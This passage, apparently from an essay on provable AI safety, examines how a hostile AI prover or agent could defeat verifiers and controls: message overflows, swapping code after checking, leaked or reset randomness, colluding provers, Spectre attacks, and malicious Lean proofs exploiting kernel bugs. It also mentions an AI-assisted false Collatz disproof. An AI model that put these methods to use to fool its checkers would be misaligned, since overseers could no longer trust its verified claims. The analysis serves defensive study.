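Suppose the agent has spent 1,500 euros of a 2,000-euro budget, and the model of the payment tool allows a fee of up to 25 euros. The agent can prove that a payment of 475 euros is allowed, since the total is at most 2,000. It can't prove this for a payment of 480, because the total could reach 2,005. If the payment company actually charges a fee of 30 euros, the payment of 475 still has a valid proof, but the family overspends its budget by 5 euros.

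Ciliberto and colleagues prove in Lean that, under four conditions, the contract holds throughout, whatever the agent does. The models must cover everything the tools can do, the records must continue to match the world, the contract must capture what its parties want protected, and the agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. The last condition is the message-only assumption, stated as a premise of the theorem. Their example of a poor contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They don't report tests of how often agents find the proofs in time, or of what the system would cost to use.

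*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) goes further and removes the need for a proof about the AI's code. It considers device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware, and assumes that a possibly hostile AI writes a new driver for each machine. A proof covers one version of the code, so each new version needs a new proof. The proof also won't reveal errors in its own model of the hardware, and some driver mistakes, such as overwriting data on a disk, can't be undone.

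In this design the driver can only propose commands, and a fixed, trusted program called a mediator carries them out. Suppose the kernel requests a write of eight blocks of data to a disk starting at block 100, and the driver proposes starting at block 200 instead. A check on permissions alone would allow the command, because block 200 is a legal address and the data come from the right place. The mediator compares the command with its own copy of the kernel's request and rejects it because the starting blocks differ.

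The mediator can do this because a disk command specifies which operation it performs. Hu and colleagues contrast this with a file system that writes raw blocks, where the same write could be part of creating a folder, deleting one or corrupting the disk. To tell these apart, the mediator would have to reproduce much of the file system's work. They don't claim that their design requires trust in less code than a proof does, and their position paper doesn't include an implementation.

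Both of these newer designs bring back the run-time checks that Necula and Lee used proofs to avoid. They do so because they are meant to control effects outside the computer, and a single proof about the code can't cover those effects without a correct model of everything the code will encounter.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, and that nobody has rules for the physical world complete enough to support strong guarantees. He reasons that if people could prove that drones never crash, the proofs would be so valuable that we would already have some.

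One of Dickson's examples is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a verification tool to show that the code was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

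Safety is much harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to refuse any molecule that isn't provably safe for humans. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data for such a simulation are also missing. In 2024 Google researchers mapped about one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

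Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people asked directly which dangers they face and why these would or wouldn't occur. He also considers neural networks far too large to verify, and warns against proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. In the 32-bit floating-point format that many programs use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. He still welcomes verified software as one safeguard among several.

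Omohundro has accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion. He argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers can choose designs whose safety is easy to prove. He also argues that a proof does not require a simulation, and gives the example of a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant.

Suppose a 1-kilogram weight on a spring of stiffness $k = 100$ newtons per metre is pulled 10 centimetres to one side and released. The energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, never changes, so the weight can never swing beyond 10 centimetres. But this model leaves out outside forces. An adversary who pushes with 0.01 newtons, about the weight of a one-gram object, always in time with the motion, adds half a millimetre to the swing every second and doubles it in 200 seconds.

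A designer can deal with this by adding friction. With a drag of 1 newton for every metre per second of speed, pushes of up to 0.01 newtons cannot take the weight more than about 1.3 millimetres past the original 10 centimetres, however they are timed. This supports Omohundro's point about design. The guarantee still holds only if nobody pushes harder than 0.01 newtons, which depends on who can reach the weight.

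The spring example also shows that models don't need to be as precise as Dickson insists. The designer has to include every push that could happen, but doesn't need to predict which ones will. Similarly, if the tank's model allows for a blocked drain, the program can open the valve only below 89 litres, which keeps the tank safe whether or not the drain works. Dickson also describes the proposals as guaranteeing failure rates of zero, but the passage he quotes on DNA requires only that the risk stay below a cautious limit.

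Cautious modelling fails when the possible outcomes are too varied. Dickson asks how anyone could model the effects of a chatbot's reply, which its reader might post online, put in a speech or send to anyone. A model that allowed for everything people might do with the reply would nearly always include something harmful, so the checker would reject nearly every reply. A model that left out some reactions would let replies through, but a hostile AI could aim for those reactions. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that talk to people and weakest for simple machines whose designers can limit what reaches them.

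A commenter on Dickson's essay defends the proposals by pointing to a narrower goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. A machine can check this by comparing each order with a list, without simulating a body. But most amino acids can be encoded in several ways, about three on average, so a protein of 100 amino acids has around $10^{47}$ possible DNA sequences. The rule would have to cover all of them, as well as orders split between several machines, and it would not cover pathogens missing from the list.

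The problem arises in software as well as in physics and biology. A program's author can prove that the program never writes outside its own memory. It is much harder to prove that its ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the statement would have to include the code of that database and of every other system the program might contact.

Omohundro has since described his aim as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, which is more modest than proving that an AI always behaves safely. His approach is more promising for software, cryptography and locks, because their designs are known. The hardware that checks the proofs is harder to secure. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that this hardware detects every physically possible attack, which they list as an open problem. A device that erases its keys or destroys itself when it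 detects tampering also gives an attacker an easy way to disable it.

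## What do the models assume about what the prover can do?

Ciliberto and colleagues state explicitly that an agent must be able to act only through the Airlock. The older models have an equivalent condition in their definitions, where it is easier to miss. In an interactive proof, for example, it follows from how the tapes are arranged.

The message-only assumption combines five conditions:

1. Reading the message cannot alter the verifier.
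2. The prover cannot change the verifier, the statement or the recorded verdict by other means.
3. The prover cannot learn the verifier's random choices too early.
4. If there are several provers, they cannot communicate during the proof.
5. Producing the message has no other effect on the world.

If any of conditions 1 to 4 fails, the verifier may accept a false claim. If only condition 5 fails, the prover may do harm in some other way even if every claim the verifier accepts is true.

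### Messages that alter the verifier

A Turing machine has fixed rules that no symbol on its tape can change, but an ordinary computer stores the data a program receives in the same memory as the data that determines what the program does next.

A badly written verifier for claims that a number is composite might copy the prover's message into 16 bytes of memory, eight for each factor. The next byte holds the verdict, which starts at 0 for "reject", and the program changes it to 1 only if the factors have the right product. If the program doesn't check the message's length, a prover can claim that 7 is composite and send 17 bytes, the last of which is 1. The factors fail the test, so the program doesn't change the verdict, but the message has already set it to 1.

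Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and attackers can use one to do much more than flip a verdict. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a technique in which the overflowing message contains a list of addresses. Each address points to a few instructions that are already in the victim's program and end with a "return". The return makes the processor go to the next address on the list, so the attacker can combine these pieces into a new program without sending any code.

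### Changing the verifier, the statement or the verdict

Even if the verifier handles every message correctly, the prover may be able to affect it by means other than messages. In proof-carrying code, suppose the host checks the kernel-table program in a folder that the program's author can still write to, and loads it a moment later. Between the check and the load, the author can change instruction 6 so that it writes to the next process's tag. The host then runs a different program from the one it has a valid proof for.

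The prover may also gain control over which statement it proves. For example, a client who wants proof that a provider used a particular language model needs a commitment to that model's weights. If the client gets the commitment from the provider along with the answer, the provider can commit to a smaller model and give a valid proof that the smaller model produced the answer.

Repeating the check does not help against these attacks. Forty runs with fresh randomness make it very unlikely that a false claim is accepted by chance, but an altered verifier will accept it every time.

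### Random choices that leak

In the graph protocol, a prover with a false claim passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. If it can see the verifier's coin flips, it passes every time, no matter how many rounds there are.

The verifier can leak the result of its coin toss without sending it. Its program might find $G_0$ in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, but have to fetch $G_1$ from the slower main memory. The shuffled graph would then arrive slightly later when the coin came up tails. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) trace practical timing attacks on cryptographic programs back to 1996. They also list attacks that measured energy use, electromagnetic emissions and sound, and one that used a smartphone's light sensor.

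A partial leak weakens the protocol without destroying it. If timing lets the prover guess each coin correctly 90 percent of the time, it passes 20 rounds with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent. The verifier would need 132 rounds to get back to the original error, and it would have to know about the leak to choose that number.

In sum-check, the danger is that the prover learns a random number before it has sent its polynomial. We have already seen that a prover who knows the first number will be 6 can defend the false total of 11 by sending $59X + 77$. To find this message, it looks for a line $uX + v$ that adds up to the false total but meets the honest line, $4X + 3$, at 6:

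$$u + 2v = 11, \qquad 6u + v = 27 \pmod{101}.$$

The solution is $u = 59$ and $v = 77$. The prover can answer honestly from then on, and the verifier never catches the lie.

The prover can cheat even if it knows only that the second number will be 10. It starts with the earlier lie, $5X + 3$. The verifier picks 6, so the prover must defend 33 when the true value is 27. It then sends $20X + 57$, whose values at 0 and 1, 57 and 77, add up to 33 modulo 101. The line's value at 10 is 55, which matches the verifier's own calculation. In a protocol with 60 rounds, a prover that knows one number in advance can lie until that round and then switch to the truth.

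A larger field gives no protection if the verifier's random numbers are predictable. For example, a verifier might work modulo $2^{61}-1$ but generate its random numbers from a 16-bit seed. A prover that guesses the seed can work out every question, so it succeeds with probability at least 1 in 65,536. The formula $md/|F|$ would give an error probability of less than one in a billion billion for the two-round example, but it applies only if every number in the field is equally likely to be chosen.

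### Resetting the verifier

Some verifiers run on hardware that the prover controls. A smart card draws its power from the reader, so whoever holds the card can cut the power and restart it. Someone who controls a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, can save its state and return to it later. If the verifier has already fixed its coin tosses, it will use the same ones after each reset.

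Resetting the verifier breaks both protocols. In sum-check, the prover sends $5X + 3$ and receives the number 6. It then resets the verifier, sends $59X + 77$ instead, receives 6 again, and passes. In the graph protocol, the prover guesses the first coin and, if the verifier rejects, resets the verifier and gives the other answer. When the rounds run one after another, the prover needs at most 20 resets to learn all 20 coins, instead of about a million attempts.

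Resetting can also happen by accident. Programmers often fix a test's random seed so that they can reproduce a failure, and anyone who can run such a test twice can find out what it will check.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, defined a proof system as resettably sound if a false claim still fails when the prover can reset the verifier and make it reuse the same random coins. They asked which zero-knowledge systems, whose proofs reveal only that the statement is true, can meet this stricter requirement.

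Which problems have resettably sound zero-knowledge protocols depends on the prover's computing power. If that power is limited, and if there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, then every problem in NP has a resettably sound zero-knowledge argument. Barak and colleagues showed that, against provers with unlimited power, resettably sound zero-knowledge proofs are possible only for problems in P/poly, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it gets a short piece of advice that depends only on the length of the input. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in this class.

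A limit on the prover's computing power matters, for example, when a verifier keeps a secret key and computes each question by scrambling the prover's messages together with the key. If the prover resets the verifier and sends a different polynomial, it gets a different question, so what it learned before is useless. The prover can still try many false polynomials and hope for a question that lets one pass, much like the private retries in the hash-based proofs of outsourced computation, except that it has to reset the verifier for each attempt. But a prover with unlimited computing power could work out the key from the questions it had already seen, and then predict the rest.

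### Provers in separate rooms

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, compare their two provers to suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. The suspects may spend as long as they like preparing a joint alibi, but they can't foresee random questions. Once the questioning starts, neither can hear what the other is asked or answers.

The reward is a proof that needs no cryptographic assumption. Zero-knowledge protocols often use a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope: the prover fixes a bit, 0 or 1, keeps it hidden, and reveals it later without being able to change it. With a single prover, this usually depends on some problem being too hard for the prover or verifier to solve. With two, one prover seals the envelope and the other opens it:

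1. Before the protocol, the provers agree on a secret random number $r$, which is 0, 1 or 2.
2. The verifier tosses a coin $c$ and tells only the sealing prover.
3. To commit to a bit $m$, the sealing prover sends $r + m$ if $c = 0$ and $-r + m$ if $c = 1$, both modulo 3.
4. To open the envelope, the other prover sends $r$, and the verifier works out $m$.

The verifier can't see the bit early, because $r$ is random, so the message is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever $m$ is.

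Suppose that $r = 1$ and the sealed bit is 0, but the opening prover tries to change it to 1. If $c = 0$, the verifier holds 1, and the prover must send 0. If $c = 1$, the verifier holds 2, and the prover must send 2. The prover doesn't know $c$, so it has an even chance of choosing correctly. If it chooses wrongly, the verifier computes $m = 2$, which isn't a bit, and detects the fraud. With 100 separate commitments to the same bit, the chance of changing them all is $1/2^{100}$.

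This depends on keeping the value of $c$ from the prover that opens the sealed bit. If the other prover can pass on $c$, the opening prover can change the sealed bit every time. Ben-Or and colleagues write that the verifier "must make sure that the two provers can not communicate". They describe this as exchanging a complexity assumption for a physical separation. In their example, a bank customer inserts two cards into a cash machine, which has to keep the cards from communicating while they are inside.

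They showed that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof of this kind, and that having more than two provers adds no power. They left open whether two provers can convince a verifier of more claims than one prover can. According to *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024), Babai, Fortnow and Lund settled the question by showing that MIP, the class of problems with multi-prover proofs, equals NEXP. NEXP is like NP, but its certificates may be exponentially long. A claim 100 symbols long could have a certificate of $2^{100}$ symbols, far too many to send.

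Separating the provers stops them from making up answers as they go. Suppose the verifier asks one prover for several entries of a huge certificate and the other for just one of those entries. The second prover doesn't know which other entries the first was asked for, so it can't tailor its answer to them. The provers can pass reliably only if they both answer from a table fixed in advance. Kilian's hash tree serves the same purpose in outsourced computation, but it relies on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash instead of on keeping two provers from communicating.

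Keeping the provers from communicating is an engineering problem. Two programs on one processor share its cache, and one can slow the other's memory reads by filling the cache. A slow read could stand for 1 and a fast one for 0, which is enough to pass on $c$. If the provers are 300 kilometres apart, a light signal takes a millisecond to travel between them, so a verifier that sends both questions at the same time and requires replies within half a millisecond can rule out communication by any known means.

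### Provers that share entangled particles

The provers may also share entangled quantum particles. Measurements on these particles can be correlated in ways that no prior agreement could produce, which lets the provers coordinate even though neither can use the particles to send a message.

A simple game shows the difference. The verifier sends a random bit to each prover, and each replies with a bit. If both provers receive 1, they win when their replies differ. Otherwise, they win when their replies are the same.

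Without entanglement, the provers can win at most three of the four cases, or 75 percent. If they win the three cases in which their replies must match, each prover's answer to 0 equals both of the other's answers. All four answers are then the same, so the provers lose when both questions are 1. With entangled particles, they can win about 85 percent of the time.

Suppose a verifier requires 800 wins out of 1,000 games. Ordinary provers would pass less than once in a thousand tests, while entangled provers would almost always pass. If a protocol's soundness proof relied on the 75 percent limit, the protocol would fail against entangled provers even though the mathematics was correct. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) notes that some two-prover systems are sound against ordinary provers but not against entangled ones.

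One response is to design for the stronger prover. *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (Ito and Vidick, 2012) constructs a system that covers every problem in NEXP and stays sound even if the provers share entanglement. Later work showed that the verifier can also exploit the entanglement by setting harder tasks, since entangled provers can do more.

In *MIP\*=RE* (2020), Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that $\mathrm{MIP}^*$, the class of problems a verifier can check by questioning all-powerful provers who may share entanglement, is exactly RE. RE contains the problems for which a computer search will eventually confirm every true claim but may run forever on a false one. The best-known example is whether a given program ever stops, which no computer can answer correctly for every program. If the program does stop, two entangled provers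 can convince the verifier of it by answering one question each, and if it doesn't, no pair of provers can succeed with probability above 1/2. The verifier's work grows only polynomially with the length of the program, however long the program runs before it stops.

The class can't be larger than RE. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains that a computer can go through the provers' possible strategies one by one and calculate how often each succeeds. If a claim is true, the computer will eventually find a strategy that succeeds often enough.

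The problems a verifier can check depend on what the provers share. Provers that can talk freely are no better than a single prover, which lets the verifier check only problems in PSPACE. Provers that can't communicate extend this to NEXP, and provers that can't communicate but share entangled particles extend it to RE. These conditions are physical, and the verifier can't confirm them by reading the messages.

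### Effects that the proof does not cover

Condition 5 differs from the others because no soundness theorem depends on it. The factors 89 and 97 show that 8633 is composite even if the prover that sent them is breaking into other computers.

Suppose a hospital sends a million patient records to a rented server and asks for the average cost of treatment. The server returns the right average with a valid proof, and its owner sells the records. The hospital can check the average in a fraction of a second, but it can't tell from the proof who has copied the records. If the server never returns an answer, the hospital has nothing to verify, and the owner still has the records.

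A breach of condition 5 can also lead to breaches of the others. A prover that can write files while it searches for a proof may be able to overwrite the verifier's program. One that can open network connections may be able to contact another prover. Soundness doesn't logically require isolating the prover, but in practice isolation may be what keeps the verifier's program and coins out of the prover's reach.

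In proof-carrying code, the host runs the prover's code after accepting its proof, and the safety policy limits only the effects included in the host's model of the machine.

### Spectre and the limits of the machine model

Necula and Lee's imaginary processor carries out one instruction after another, whereas real processors predict what comes next. When a program reaches a test that depends on a value in main memory, the value may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. In the meantime, the processor predicts the test's result from past runs, saves its registers, and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it restores the registers and takes the other path. Because the program gets the right result either way, designers assumed that wrong predictions had no consequences for security.

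Kocher and colleagues showed that they do. Suppose a host lets a stranger's program read a list of 16 bytes and a table of 65,536 bytes, and nothing else. The program receives a number $x$. If $x$ is less than 16, it reads item $x$ of the list, multiplies the value by 256 and reads that place in the table. A byte is at most 255, so the place is at most 65,280, which is inside the table. The policy is therefore easy to prove. An attack goes as follows:

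1. The attacker runs the program many times with $x$ below 16, so the processor learns to expect that the test will succeed.
2. The attacker makes sure that the length of the list is not in the cache, and runs the program with $x = 1000$. While the processor waits for the length, it guesses that the test will succeed.
3. It reads the byte 1,000 places after the start of the list, which belongs to someone else. If this byte is 83, the processor loads place 21,248 of the table into the cache.
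4. The length arrives, and the processor sees its mistake and restores the registers. The cache stays as it is.
5. The attacker times a read at each multiple of 256 in the table. Place 21,248 responds faster than the others, and 21,248 divided by 256 is 83.

By repeating this with other values of $x$, the attacker can read the rest of the memory. The imaginary processor would never have stopped the program, because every read the program completes is allowed, so the proof of safety is still valid for the model. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the flaw on Intel and AMD chips and on ARM-based phone processors. They also wrote a JavaScript program, of the kind any web page can contain, that read data from the memory of the browser running it.

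Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, explain why a correct chip can leak information. They distinguish a chip's visible state, such as its registers and memory, from its internal state, which also includes the cache and the records it uses for guessing. Many internal states correspond to the same visible state. A chip is correct if it takes every program through the right visible states, so its designers can handle the rest of the internal state however they like.

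For example, a program could read address A if a secret bit is 1 and address B if it is 0, and then clear its registers. The visible state is the same in both cases, but the cache now holds either A or B. Anyone with a clock can tell which by timing a read. Removing accurate clocks doesn't solve the problem, because a program can repeat a small delay until it is long enough to measure. A 100-nanosecond difference repeated 10,000 times adds up to a millisecond.

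"Spectre is here to stay" concludes that a stranger's code can read everything in the address space it shares with other code, and that there is no known complete defence in software. It adds that this calls proofs of type safety into question, even on a verified chip. Chrome stopped relying on programming-language rules to keep web pages' secrets apart and began to use separate processes, which have separate memory. Necula and Lee's method instead runs a stranger's code inside the kernel, where it shares the kernel's memory.

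A host can extend its model to include wrong guesses. It would then reject the program above, because the read must be safe even when the processor guesses the test's result wrongly. The author could fix the program by keeping only the last four binary digits of $x$ before using it. That turns 1,000 into 8, so the read stays inside the list even after a wrong guess. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, describes formal models of this sort. The Linux kernel's verifier also checks for some dangerous guesses. According to *VeriFence* (2024), the verifier prevents programs from using them to escape their limits, with one exception that nobody has managed to exploit to leak sensitive kernel data. But the verifier doesn't protect secrets that the programs themselves handle, such as cryptographic keys.

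The extended model also has to match the chip, and researchers keep finding differences. In late September 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported an attack called Branch Target Reuse. It works because a processor may remember where a deleted program used to jump. If the system puts a new program in the same memory, the processor may briefly jump to the old location, which could be in the middle of a new instruction. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* explains that the same bytes can be read as different instructions when the processor starts at a different point.

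A verifier that checks the new program from its first instruction therefore never examines the instructions that the processor briefly runs. According to Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory*, the researchers used small classic BPF filter programs to extract a scrambled copy of the administrator's password on Intel machines. Necula and Lee had compared their own system with classic BPF. Linux now clears the processor's predictions when it reuses the memory of these filter programs.

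Clearing predictions can also fail. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* describes how Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan corrupted the predictions again between the clearing and their next use. On one AMD chip, that gap was just two instructions long.

These attacks also threaten interactive proofs when the prover and verifier share a computer. Mcilroy and colleagues point out that Spectre puts all data in memory at risk, including data that no program is using. A verifier that stores the result of a coin toss may therefore reveal it to a prover on the same machine, even if the verifier's program is correct and never sends the result.

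### The five conditions in the three models

| Condition | Interactive proofs | Proof-carrying code | Outsourced computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the message cannot alter the verifier | True by definition, since the verifier's rules are fixed | The host's checker must handle every possible file safely | The client's verifier must handle every possible proof safely |
| The prover cannot otherwise change the verifier, statement or verdict | True by definition, since the statement is read-only and the prover can write only messages | The host must run the same copy that it checked, and the author must not be able to alter it | The client must choose the program and input itself and keep its own record of them |
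| The prover cannot learn random choices too early | Soundness depends on it | Not needed, because the checker uses no randomness | Soundness depends on it in interactive protocols. If a hash supplies the questions, the client relies on the hash and on a limit to the prover's attempts |
| Separate provers cannot communicate | Needed only with several provers, where soundness depends on it | Not needed, because one author supplies the proof | Needed only if the client compares answers from separate servers |
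| Producing the message has no other effect | True by definition, but soundness does not depend on it | Nothing limits what the author does elsewhere. The policy limits the accepted program only as far as the machine model is accurate | Nothing stops the server from copying the client's data or running other programs |

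## Do today's proof checkers hold up against a hostile prover?

Plans for provable AI safety need a proof checker that can handle any file a hostile prover sends. The one most used with AI is Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 and that a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), now develops. AI companies use it on a very large scale. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Lean FRO ran the code, which is too long for anyone to read, through Lean's checker and reported "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

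### From a source file to a proof term

People usually write a Lean proof as a series of commands called tactics, such as "simplify both sides" or "look for an arithmetic proof". Each tactic is a program, which Lean's elaborator runs when someone builds the file. The result is a proof term, a complete proof in Lean's logic. The kernel then checks the term's type, much as Necula and Lee's checker did.

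Suppose the statement is "if P and Q, then Q and P". A tactic may search for the proof in any way, but it must produce a term such as "take a proof $h$ of 'P and Q', and return the second part of $h$ followed by the first". The kernel computes the term's type and accepts the proof because that type matches the statement. If a bug made the tactic return the two parts in their original order, the term would prove only "if P and Q, then P and Q", and the kernel would reject it.

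A single error in the kernel can make every theorem it accepts untrustworthy. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it. A prover that gets one proof of False past the kernel can then "prove" that 7 is composite or that a dangerous program is safe.

### Building a file runs its author's code

A Lean source file can define new tactics, which Lean runs during the build, whereas the factors 89 and 97 are only data. These tactics can do anything the user's account allows, including deleting files. They can also add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it, or change Lean's notation so that a line that looks like one statement means another. Building a hostile file without protection therefore breaks the condition that reading the prover's message cannot alter the verifier.

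Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is a mathematician's account of what happened when Anthropic asked for an opinion on its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician put the code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, and soon ran out of memory. The build succeeded only on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

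Some users have suggested restricting what a Lean file can run. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls this misguided because an attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory without going through the elaborator. He wants the kernel to run in its own process and reject bad terms without help.

### Honest and malicious proofs

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author wants it to be valid. A malicious proof is meant to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the system. As a precaution, the manual counts any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious, even if the AI had no intention of cheating.

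The manual then describes four checks, each stronger than the one before:

| Check | What it establishes | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | The authors of all the imported files |
| A list of the axioms behind the theorem | Neither the proof nor anything it uses has a gap or an unexpected assumption | The honesty of those authors |
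| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass the kernel a second time, so none of them skipped it | The format of the stored files, and a build that did no damage |
| Comparator | The proof matches a trusted copy of the statement, and the build ran in a sandbox | The trusted copy, the sandbox, Comparator and the kernel |

The second check is necessary because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for missing proofs. If an AI proves a theorem from ten smaller results and uses `sorry` for one of them, the blue marks still appear next to the main theorem, but the gap shows up in the list of axioms.

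The list also shows when a proof relies on running compiled code instead of the kernel's slower calculation. Such a proof adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base, and neither lean4checker nor Comparator can check the proof.

### How Comparator handles a hostile proof

Lean FRO developed Comparator for competitions in which AI systems prove theorems. The user writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes these steps:

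1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox. The build can read the computer's files, but apart from the system's device files it can write only to the project's build folder.
2. A separate program, in a tighter sandbox, exports the compiled result as plain data, which lists the definitions, statements and proof terms.
3. Comparator repeats both steps for the solution.
4. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is the same in both sets of data.
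5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
6. It feeds the solution's data to the kernel. The user can also require approval from nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

The fourth step blocks an easy trick. Suppose the challenge is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A solution could define "prime" to mean "positive whole number" and then prove a statement with the same wording, writing 10, for example, as 1 + 9. Comparator would reject it because the two definitions of "prime" differ.

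Comparator also avoids loading the solution's compiled files. Lean copies these files straight into memory and follows the addresses inside them, so a malformed file could corrupt the checker, just as the 17-byte message overwrote the verdict on the number 7. The exported data instead goes through an ordinary parser, which can reject malformed input.

### What Comparator assumes

The documentation lists six assumptions, most of which are parts of the message-only assumption. The user must control the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's settings. The user must not have built the solution or any other suspect file beforehand, because that build might have rewritten the challenge. The sandboxing and exporting programs must be in place. Together, these conditions keep the prover from changing the verifier or the statement.

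Comparator is secure only if the sandbox keeps the solution's code from escaping and the user runs Comparator from an account without special privileges. Code that escapes can alter the checker and anything else on the computer. The sandbox has a known flaw that Linux 7.1 is due to fix, and the recommended command includes an extra restriction to guard against it.

The sixth assumption is that the kernel is correct or, if the user turns on nanoda, that at least one of the two kernels is. Isolation cannot remove the need for this assumption, because a kernel must eventually check the proof term.

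Comparator makes no random choices and deals with one prover, so it doesn't need secret coins or separate rooms. It also doesn't limit what else an AI does while looking for the proof.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

In March 2026 a search for kernel bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. That search missed a Lean kernel bug that Patrick Hulin later found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix on 22 July. A malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator users were not affected.

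The next bug did affect them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

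The proof was wrong, and on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The bug was that the kernel did not check part of certain nested types, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

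Getting past both kernels took two unrelated bugs. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel missed, but it had a separate bug, which its developers had already fixed in a newer version. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date. The case also shows a limit of the usual argument for a second checker, which assumes that invalid proofs are random. If two checkers each accept one invalid proof in a million, and their mistakes are unrelated, a random invalid proof has one chance in a trillion of passing both. But a hostile prover can search for a proof that exploits a mistake in each checker, as the proof in this case did.

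De Moura calls the Collatz flaw a programming mistake that left Lean's logic intact. In SpecialJ, the checker worked properly but one of its published rules was false. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists the fixes, including one for a second bug that could make Comparator accept an invalid proof when it used only Lean's kernel. A patch release on 21 August, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), fixed further bugs in the kernel and in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean programs run. Selsam reported three more ways to prove False,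 which *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed on 14 September.

| Fixed | Location of the fault | What a malicious proof could get past |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel: definitions with hidden contents | The official kernel, but not Comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel: nested types | Comparator, and also an outdated nanoda |
| 10 August | Kernel: telling propositions from other types | Comparator without nanoda |
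| 14 September | Kernel: stored results of earlier comparisons | The official kernel, while nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 14 September | Kernel: a different test for propositions | The official kernel and nanoda |
| 14 September | Runtime: keeping track of data in use | The official kernel, on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory |

The case in the fifth row is more worrying than the Collatz bug for anyone who relies on two kernels, because one false proof passed both without needing a second, unrelated mistake. Different programmers had written the two kernels in different languages, but both kernels had to implement the same complicated logic.

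### Faults outside the kernel

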